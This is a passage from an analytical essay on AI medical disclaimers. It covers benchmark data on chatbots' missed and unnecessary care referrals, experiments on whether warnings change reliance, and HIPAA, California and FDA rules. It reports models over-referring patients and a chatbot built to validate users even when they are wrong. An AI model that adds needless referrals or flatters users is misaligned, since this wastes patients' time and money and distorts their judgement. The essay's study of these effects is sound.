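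In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) measured both kinds of error in 11 models. They built cases in which a patient reveals information in stages, and decided for each stage whether the model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. "Missed care" in the table is the share of cases needing a professional in which the model didn't recommend one. "Unnecessary care" is the share of the other cases in which the model recommended one. The researchers ran each model with no instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do.

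| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 61.8% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 43.1% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 6.5% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

For three of these four models, the instruction reduced missed care and increased unnecessary care. Filters have a similar trade-off between recall and precision. The instruction had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer can't assume that asking a model to be safe will make it refer more people.

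Many of the unnecessary referrals were premature. When the patient had not yet given enough information, only 19.0% of answers included a request for more without the instruction, and 33.5% with it. A person who writes only "I feel dizzy" may have a medical emergency or may just need to eat, and a referral at that point can end the conversation before it is clear which. However, Hua and colleagues limited answers to 300 tokens, which may have cut off some recommendations that came late.

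Unnecessary visits take patients' time and money and add to crowding in emergency departments, which Hua and colleagues link to delays and worse outcomes for other patients. They also cite research on alert fatigue among clinicians, who override many warnings when most are irrelevant. Patients may react to constant referrals in the same way, although that research doesn't test this.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), another test of medical advice, found that even strong models both recommended unnecessary care and missed care that patients needed. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), cited by Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. Adding "I am not a doctor" to every answer would raise the disclaimer rate to 100% without correcting any of the advice.

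## Experiments on whether disclaimers change what people do

A disclaimer doesn't correct bad advice, but it could prevent harm if it led people to check the advice before following it. For that to happen, a user has to notice the disclaimer, understand it, believe it applies to this answer, and act on it.

Suppose 100 people receive the invented toothache answer, which recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol and ends with "not medical advice". Suppose also that 60% of them notice the disclaimer, and 90% of those understand it. Of those who understand it, 40% think it matters for a simple question about a painkiller, and half of those look up the dose. About 11 of the 100 people would then look up the dose (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.108).

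Clearer wording would hardly help, since even if everyone understood the disclaimer, the number of people who check would rise only to 12. If everyone who understood it also thought it applied to the answer, 27 would check. But people have little reason to think it applies to a particular answer when the same sentence appears under every health answer.

The disclaimer protects even fewer people than these figures suggest, because some of the 11 would have looked up the dose anyway. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes" can at most remind these people of what they already think.

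People can also check an answer and miss the mistake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Their review found that nearly all experiments measure reliance but few directly measure doubt or checking, so when a warning fails, it is usually unclear at which step. It also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions researchers have tried.

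### A spoken disclaimer after harmful drug advice

The clearest positive result comes from a study that predates ChatGPT, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021). In it, 32 people read four questions about medication aloud to simulated voice assistants. A researcher operated the assistants and played potentially harmful answers that Siri, Alexa or Google Home had given in an earlier study. In one case, someone who has asthma and takes a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache. The assistant lists aspirin and similar painkillers, which can cause serious bleeding in people on blood thinners.

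After half of the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". The researchers then asked, "Given this situation and the agent's response, what would you do?" People said they would contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

Despite the fivefold increase, in 45 of the 64 cases people heard the disclaimer and still didn't plan to contact a professional. In 54 of all 128 cases, people said they would follow the harmful advice, and Bickmore and colleagues don't report that the disclaimer reduced that number. Some of the people who chose a doctor might otherwise have looked for more information, which was the second most common plan.

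The disclaimer may also have suggested the answer to the researchers' question. The last words the assistant spoke before people replied were "a doctor", although the question itself didn't mention doctors and people could reply in their own words. Each person also heard two assistants with the disclaimer and two without, so the difference was easy to spot, as was what the researchers were probably interested in. Saying "I'd ask my doctor" takes no effort, but getting an appointment about a headache does. The experiment therefore shows that the disclaimer reminded people of doctors, but it doesn't show that any of them would have called one.

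In the same experiment, each assistant repeated the question before answering, either correctly or in a garbled form based on real speech-recognition errors. People said they would follow the harmful advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. Unlike the disclaimer, the garbled question gave them a reason to doubt that particular answer. But this cue can also mislead, since the advice was just as harmful when the assistant had understood the question.

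### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI's answer when it is wrong. A disclaimer could reduce over-reliance by making people ignore the AI altogether, but they would then lose its good advice too. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025; first posted in December 2024) measured both. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice, and the advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

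One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw a disclaimer under it that began "Remember to verify this information" and said that the AI might not know the full context. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The last group saw the reasoning but not the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The analysis covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Bo and colleagues divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling the two apart. For the jars, "followed" in the table means a person moved more than halfway towards the AI's number.

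| Task and measure | No warning | Disclaimer | Highlighting | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Jars: ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

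On the logic questions, people followed less bad advice with the disclaimer without following less good advice, and the ratio rose significantly (*p* = 0.04). The disclaimer was also the only version in which people's confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice. With the highlighting, people followed bad advice less often but also seemed to reject good advice more often.

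However, this evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions, scored the jars in three ways, and compared the ratio with and without an intervention twelve times in all. Only this comparison was significant, so it may well be a chance result. The final answers to the logic questions were also no more accurate with the disclaimer.

In the jar task, the disclaimer mainly made people more hesitant. The share who almost completely adopted bad advice fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who did so with good advice also seemed to fall, from 47% to 39%. The results may have differed between the tasks because people could check a logical argument by rereading it, but couldn't count beans that were hidden from view.

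Whether general hesitancy is useful depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the jar figures in the table applied to an assistant that gives 95 good answers and 5 bad ones. With the disclaimer, people would follow 0.4 fewer bad answers (8% of 5) and 5.7 fewer good ones (6% of 95). The disclaimer would be worthwhile only if following a bad answer did at least 14 times as much harm as ignoring a good one. That might be true for drug doses but is unlikely for recipes. The differences behind this calculation were not statistically significant, so it only illustrates the trade-off.

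The experiment may also have made people unusually careful, because they had to think about each question before seeing the advice. Most people who ask ChatGPT a question haven't already written down their own answer. On the other hand, Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who wanted to follow the disclaimer had few ways to do so.

### ChatGPT's own warning

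Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT users see: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. The students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

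This is a better outcome measure than Bickmore and colleagues', because the students made a decision instead of predicting one. But they rarely followed ChatGPT even without a warning, which left little over-reliance to reduce. The result is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without the warning. And because both diagnoses were plausible, a change wasn't necessarily a mistake.

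In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same disclaimer on members of the public. Participants read a one-sided article, which they knew ChatGPT had written, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. People who then saw the disclaimer agreed with the article's claims, and trusted AI-generated text, about as much as those who didn't. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

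Another group first read a 174-word passage on why AI makes mistakes. They trusted AI-generated text less, but the article influenced them just as much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the source may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

A further experiment tested a 77-word correction on a new article that cited invented experts and statistics. The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence, and when readers had also seen a general explanation of AI's faults beforehand, the article had no detectable influence. The experiment didn't include the disclaimer, so it can't directly compare the two, but the correction had the advantage of telling readers what was wrong. An assistant could add such a correction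 only if a content check had already found the error.

### Less trust, but the same opinion

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was much larger, with 2,610 participants. Each discussed a real dispute from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three:

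- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they had been in the dispute and whether they should do something to repair the situation, such as apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues report the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

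The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. At *d* = −0.18, a typical person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's moral qualities less than about 57% of the people who saw no banner did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

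None of the banners measurably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to resolve the dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI but not how much it influences them, and that they may give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good for willingness to repair the dispute. The longest warning had almost exactly zero effect on it, and the confidence interval excludes an improvement of 0.15, the smallest the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The evidence is weaker for how right people felt. The longest warning lowered this by 0.09, nearly as much as it lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11), although only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The confidence interval for how right people felt includes reductions of up to 0.20, so the warning could have had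 a worthwhile effect that the experiment failed to detect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. People who saw a warning felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot as people who didn't, and flattery may work through those feelings, not through a judgement about the chatbot's reliability. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. In terms of the four steps, they may have understood the warning but not thought it applied to their own quarrel. Even someone who thought it did apply would have learned only that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, not whether they were wrong this time.

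Longer, more specific warnings can lower trust more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of language models. The 500 participants couldn't easily skip the cards because they had to wait five seconds and then rate each card's importance. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45, and by more when they dealt specifically with health.

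But on average, people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI than people who read the standard disclaimer. Confidence was higher with the cards among participants who knew more about AI, and lower among those who were less fond of analytical thinking. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the cards improved anyone's decisions, and more confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

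### Fifteen answers about health

*But it sounded confident* resembles a direct test of health disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven had disclaimers and eight did not. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for answers without one.

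The two ranges are almost the same, but comparing them may understate how useful the disclaimers were, because the answers also differed in accuracy. Six of the seven disclaimers were attached to accurate advice, while half of the answers without one were inaccurate, and people have more reason to want a second opinion on bad advice.

The heartburn answer with the 89% result told the user to ignore the symptom because "heartburn is never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for professional advice. More than three-quarters of the participants recognised that the answer was inaccurate, so most of them probably wanted a second opinion for that reason and would have wanted one even without the disclaimer.

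An AI model had also written the disclaimers, which ranged from "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" to advice to consult a healthcare provider. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious over time. The 41% figure may also be a mistake, because at least a fifth of the responses to that answer are missing from the percentages published for the answers without disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron describe the results as exploratory. The results are too weak to show whether disclaimers work.

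### Why the spoken disclaimer stood out

The spoken disclaimer that Bickmore and colleagues tested may have worked because it named a doctor, which gave people somewhere to turn. Their abstract describes it as telling people not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician, but the sentence people heard was a general statement, so a specific instruction doesn't explain its success. ChatGPT's warning does include an instruction, to "check important info", but leaves people to work out which information is important and where to check it. Neither Kıyak and colleagues nor Spearing and colleagues found that this warning had any effect.

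It may also have mattered that the assistant spoke the disclaimer. A spoken sentence is harder to ignore than a banner, so more people probably noticed it. But noticing a warning isn't enough, because nearly everyone must have noticed the cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and the cards still didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

The most convincing explanation for the different results is that the researchers measured different things. Bickmore and colleagues asked people what they would do, and people could answer "ask a doctor" without deciding whether the advice was wrong. A general disclaimer doesn't help people choose between their own answer and the AI's, as Bo and colleagues' participants had to, or reconsider their own behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had to.

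Willingness to apologise was also only a stated intention, and the banners didn't change it. But none of the banners mentioned apologising, whereas the spoken disclaimer mentioned what people then said they would do. This fits the suspicion that people took their answer from the disclaimer.

Still, the experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to settle this. One used drug advice, another used personal quarrels, and the number of participants ranged from 32 to 2,610. A better test would give everyone the same harmful advice, vary the disclaimer's wording and whether people hear or read it, and record whether they contact a doctor.

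### Warnings that people stop noticing

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The best evidence comes from computer security warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual processing areas fell when people saw a warning a second time and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

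The same is probably true of AI disclaimers, since many are identical sentences that a regular user sees every day. In the toothache example, if the share of people who notice the disclaimer fell from 60% to 10%, the number who check the dose would fall from 11 in 100 to about 2.

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether disclaimers lose their effect when people see them repeatedly. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times, and Ibrahim and colleagues' saw a banner during a single conversation. Some of Bickmore and colleagues' participants predicted that they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time, but this is weaker evidence than a measured change in behavior. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect of a fixed disclaimer would last, and they suggest that it may work best for new users or in occasional use.

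If people do habituate to AI disclaimers, most of these experiments overstate how well disclaimers work in everyday use, because they measured people's first few encounters. Changing the design or showing the disclaimer less often could slow habituation. Bickmore and colleagues recommend a warning only when the assistant detects that someone wants medical advice they could act on.

### Can a disclaimer raise trust?

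More worryingly, a disclaimer may increase people's trust in an assistant. One participant in Bickmore and colleagues' study liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others said it made the assistant seem more professional or made them feel safer.

These comments are mostly about the product rather than its advice, and someone can think well of a company for warning them and still heed the warning. Another participant found the advice more credible without the disclaimer. The disclaimer made no significant difference to people's choice of which assistant they would use again.

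Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, makes the stronger claim that disclaimers can create overconfidence because people read them as a sign of honesty, based on some written comments in a survey of 52 people. The survey's ratings don't support this claim, and also show how unreliable such self-reports can be. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that had one.

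The larger experiments suggest that disclaimers lower trust or have no effect on it. Ibrahim and colleagues' explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, and Zhou and colleagues' cards lowered it more. ChatGPT's own warning made no significant difference to trust in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, and neither did the plain "This chatbot is AI" banner. So there is little reason to think that disclaimers generally raise trust, although they may do so for some people.

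A company's advertising could also make the problem worse. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the disclaimer also promotes the product, and that describing an AI as reliable or vetted invites people to treat its answers as already checked. Experiments that show participants a disclaimer but no advertising do not measure this effect.

### Behaviour in a hospital

Almost everything in these experiments happened on a screen, within an hour and with little at stake. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies are rare. The largest trial to record real behaviour covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, but it tested access to a chatbot, not the effect of a disclaimer.

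*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly chose which patients could use a medical chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot added cautions, such as warnings about side effects or the risks of self-medication, to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time.

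Consultations followed the same pattern. Among patients without access to the chatbot, 87% received a prescription and 23% had a diagnostic test. Among those with access, the share who received a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower and the share who had a test was 2.7 points higher. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that using it made a prescription 27 points less likely.

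The cautions may have caused this, but so may the rest of the chatbot's advice, because every patient who used it received both. If the cautions did, the reason could be that they were more specific than a standard disclaimer. A patient who has read about an antibiotic's side effects can ask the doctor about them, whereas "this is not medical advice" gives the patient nothing to ask about.

It is unclear whether the change was an improvement. Doctors in China often prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that patients' health suffered in the short term. But they can't rule out that some patients missed medicines they needed, or that the extra tests wasted money. Patients with access also said they were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

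A similar trial could test the warnings themselves. If every patient had access to the chatbot but only half saw its warnings, researchers could use the hospital's records to measure how much of the change the warnings caused.

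## Medical rules that prescribe a form: HIPAA's identifier list and California's AI notice

The law may require a safeguard before a hospital shares a patient's record or a clinic sends a patient an AI-written message. Some rules prescribe a form, such as a list of identifiers to remove or a notice to put at the top. Others require a judgement about content, such as whether anyone could still identify the patient. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals use either kind.

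### Two ways to de-identify a record

HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits what hospitals may do with health information that identifies a patient, but not with de-identified information. A hospital can therefore give de-identified notes to an AI company without asking the patients. HIPAA doesn't require a contract that forbids the company to re-identify those patients. HHS, the US health department, describes two methods of de-identification.

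The first, Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, including those of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient.

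The second method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical or scientific experience assesses whether the likely recipients could identify a patient from the text, alone or combined with other information reasonably available to them. The expert must find that this risk is "very small" and document the analysis. HHS doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree. It also sets no numerical threshold, because the risk from the same data varies by setting. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains with either method.

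### One note, two results

The earlier note about the island beekeeper contained no name or date. Suppose the full version reads: "Ruth Calder, 68, seen by Dr Lee on 14 March 2026. Retired ferry captain and the island's only beekeeper. Drinking heavily since her twin brother drowned in January 2025. Does not want her daughter, the head teacher, to find out." The table shows how each method might treat this note if it goes to a researcher in another state.

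| Detail | Safe Harbor | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder | Remove | Remove |
| 68 | Keep | Change to "60s" |
| Dr Lee | May keep | Remove, since the name points to the island |
| 14 March 2026 | Keep only the year | May keep |
| Island's only beekeeper | Remove under the catch-all | Remove |
| Retired ferry captain | Depends on what the hospital knows | Change to "retired" |
| Twin brother drowned in January 2025 | Remove the month; the rest depends on what the hospital knows | Change to "a bereavement" |
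| Daughter, the head teacher | Probably remove under the catch-all | Change to "a relative" |
| Heavy drinking | Keep | Keep |

HHS gives "current President of State University" as an example of a unique characteristic. "The island's only beekeeper" is just as specific, so a careful person would remove it, but software that looks only for the other 17 kinds of identifier would leave it in.

The methods differ most on the ferry and the drowning. Under Safe Harbor, these details can stay unless the hospital has actual knowledge that they could identify the patient, which HHS defines as "clear and direct knowledge". HHS gives the example of a hospital that knows a patient's unusually large multiple birth was in the news. A clinic on the island would know about the drowning, so it couldn't release the note with that detail. But if a mainland hospital group holds the note and its software cleans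 it along with a million others, perhaps nobody there has read it. HHS doesn't let a hospital ignore an obvious clue, such as "former president of the State University", but it is less clear that a drowned twin counts as obvious.

An expert has to consider the drowning even if no one at the hospital has noticed it. HHS suggests asking whether a detail is stable, whether it also appears in a source that names people, and whether it distinguishes the patient from others. The brother's death is a permanent fact, a local newspaper probably named him, and few people have a twin who drowned that year, so the expert would probably generalise the detail.

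Expert determination can also preserve more of the record than Safe Harbor, which removes the day and month of an appointment regardless of the risk. Few people outside the clinic know when Calder had her appointment, so an expert might keep the full date. The researcher could then see how long after her brother's death she was still drinking.

The expert's answer depends on who will receive the note. If the researcher lived on the island, the expert would have to remove much more, and might not approve the release. But HIPAA doesn't stop the researcher from passing a de-identified note to someone who lives there, so the expert may want a contract that forbids it.

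### For and against a list

A list is easy to apply and audit. Two people checking a spreadsheet for phone numbers will nearly always agree, but experts could disagree about whether a re-identification risk is "very small". A small clinic can follow the list without hiring a statistician. HHS describes Safe Harbor as a simple method and doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's ability to re-identify people.

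The list also removes some of the most revealing combinations of facts. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for over 50% of US residents. Safe Harbor reduces these to year of birth, sex and, in most areas, the first three digits of the ZIP code, a combination that is unique for about 0.04%. In a table that contains only such fields, a form check can work very well.

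HIPAA's identifier list works less well on free text, which has no fixed set of fields. HHS warns that a doctor's account of a patient's history may make the patient easy to identify, and the studies of redacted text described earlier found the same. A listed identifier must still be removed from free text if someone can recognise it as one. In one HHS example, a hospital may keep the words "Newark, NJ" in a note because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident.

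The actual-knowledge condition may also discourage hospitals from testing their own redaction. Notes that a hospital manages to re-identify become protected again, but a hospital that never tries may never learn anything that would prevent their release. HHS also says that knowing about published re-identification studies doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. Otherwise, any hospital whose staff read the research might be unable to use Safe Harbor. But HHS's position also means that evidence of the method's weaknesses has little effect on whether a hospital may use it.

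Safe Harbor is demanding for an automatic filter in one respect, because it allows no misses among recognisable identifiers. By the earlier calculation, a filter with 98% recall would fail it on about a third of documents with 20 identifiers, even if the missed items were harmless. An expert could instead include the filter's measured miss rate in the overall risk, and might approve its output for a small group of trusted researchers but not for publication.

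Expert determinations can become outdated as search tools improve. HIPAA doesn't require an expiry date, although some experts set one. After that date, a hospital needs a new assessment before it releases more data, but text it has already released doesn't automatically lose its de-identified status.

### Who has to follow HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health plans, to clearinghouses that process health data, and to providers that carry out certain transactions electronically. It also applies to their business associates, companies that handle patient information on their behalf. If Calder's clinic hires an AI company to summarise her notes, the clinic and the company normally both have to comply.

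Many consumer chatbots fall outside these categories. If Calder pastes the same note into a chatbot on her own account, the chatbot company is usually acting for her rather than her clinic. HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but generally not the one she pasted, although other privacy laws may protect that one. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, contrasts chatbots tied to a regulated insurer or provider with ChatGPT Health, which has no such tie even though users can upload their medical records to it.

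Removing all 18 identifiers does not necessarily make a consumer chatbot HIPAA compliant. The law may not apply to the company, and where it does, Safe Harbor requires more than removing the identifiers.

### California's notice on AI messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) notes that the requirement doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

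According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the law also requires the notice to appear at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. That makes it easier to see than a clause in the terms of service.

A clinic doesn't need the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule, and separate provisions cover licensed clinics and facilities. As of May 2026, the history note in the California Legislature's *California § 1339.75* (2024) listed no amendments.

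AB 3030 doesn't directly regulate the content of a clinic's AI messages to patients, according to LexBlog. If a clinic's AI sends a patient the toothache answer with its dangerous dose of paracetamol, the message still satisfies the law as long as it carries the notice and a contact number. A clinic whose AI gives the correct dose without the notice breaks the law unless a provider has reviewed the message.

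### Can a notice replace review?

Critics can argue that AB 3030 lets a clinic add a notice to AI-written messages instead of having someone review them, even though only review catches mistakes. Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-written messages a month, and 100 of them contain a serious error. If a nurse needs a minute to review each message, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, while adding the notice takes almost no time. If the nurse catches 80% of the errors, 20 messages with serious errors still reach patients, compared with all 100 if the clinic only adds the notice.

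To prevent as much harm, the notice would have to make 80 of those 100 patients check advice they otherwise wouldn't have checked. The figures for the clinic are invented, but that is far more than the effect in the most encouraging experiment in the previous section, where a spoken disclaimer increased the share of people who said they would contact a health professional by only 24 percentage points.

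The law's defenders can reply that without it, clinics could still send unreviewed messages and let patients assume a doctor had written them. Patients have an interest in knowing who wrote their medical advice, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* describes the law's aims as transparency, informed decisions and accountability, and transparency doesn't depend on patients getting better at spotting errors.

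The required contact instructions also make the notice more useful than a bare "this is not medical advice", because a patient who doubts the paracetamol dose knows whom to ask. They don't help if the patient has no doubts.

The exemption encourages review, since a clinic that dislikes the notice can remove it by having a provider read the message. Clinics have a good reason to pay for this review if patients distrust messages labelled as AI. But patients may ignore the label, as people often ignore repeated warnings, and then clinics lose little by keeping it.

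The word "reviewed" may be the weakest point, because a doctor who approves 50 messages in two minutes may satisfy a clinic's procedure without checking any doses. People tend to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. If the doctor approves the toothache answer without noticing the dose, and the clinic counts that as review, the patient gets the dangerous advice without the notice. A clinic can test for this by adding known errors to a sample of drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch before the messages go out.

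On balance, AB 3030 is a reasonable disclosure law, but compliance with it is poor evidence that a clinic's messages are safe. The review would be a safety control only if its error rate were measured and it covered the most dangerous messages, such as those about doses, whether or not they carried a notice.

### Chatbots that claim a licence

AB 3030 covers healthcare providers, so it doesn't require a notice from a company whose chatbot advises consumers directly. Another California law, AB 489, does cover such companies. Before AB 489, the state already banned people from using titles and phrases that falsely imply a medical licence. That ban explicitly covered only misrepresentation of individuals or corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

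The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), signed in October 2025, extends these bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court to stop it.

A rule about wording works better against false claims to hold a licence than against wrong doses, because the false claim is itself the harm. If a chatbot tells Calder "I'm a licensed addiction nurse", deleting that sentence removes the deception. A simple filter could catch many such sentences, but it would also need to catch "in my twenty years on the ward", which only implies a licence, and allow "ask a licensed nurse".

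AB 489 doesn't require the advice to be correct, so the toothache answer complies as long as the chatbot doesn't pose as a dentist. Compliance could still reduce harm if people are more likely to follow bad advice when they think it comes from a professional.

### What makes software a medical device

A label such as "not medical advice" could also affect whether a product needs approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The legal definition covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so a company might hope to avoid regulation by stating that it doesn't intend its chatbot for those purposes.

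OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health, for example, says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center piece argues that this isn't enough, because the FDA can also infer a product's intended use from its design, how the company distributes it, and what the company knows about how customers use it. If OpenAI knows that people ask about lumps and coughs, and designs a product that answers them, the disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about the product's intended use.

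The argument against treating the label as decisive is persuasive, but the piece also treats missing guardrails as proof of a medical purpose, which would be a very broad test. People also use search engines and textbooks to diagnose themselves, and the publishers know it. A stronger case would rely on the features ChatGPT Health offers specifically for medical use, such as uploading medical records or interpreting test results.

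The FDA's 2026 guidance addresses a related question: which software that supports medical decisions is not a device? FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four conditions that Congress set in 2016. Software has to meet all of them to qualify for this exclusion:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
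3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The conditions don't require the software to carry a disclaimer. A chatbot that recommends treatment to patients fails the third condition, and the FDA says software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its examples include an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. A chatbot that examines a photo of a rash would also fail the first condition, since the FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

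The FDA may not act even when software meets the definition. The guidance is not legally binding, and under separate policies the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk software. According to the Petrie-Flom Center piece, which is critical of the FDA, the agency leaves health chatbots unregulated in practice.

The 2026 version also relaxed the policy on professionals' software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that urgency still matters under the fourth condition, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check the software's reasoning.

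It is uncertain whether a language model can meet the fourth condition. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that it can't, because its answers are really based on token probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and its explanation is just more generated text. This seems too strict, because the guidance calls for a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient, but not for every internal calculation. A model that links each recommendation to a real guideline might meet the condition. But the article also warns that a model may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, and a doctor would discover that only by opening the source.

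### A disclaimer that did not satisfy the FDA

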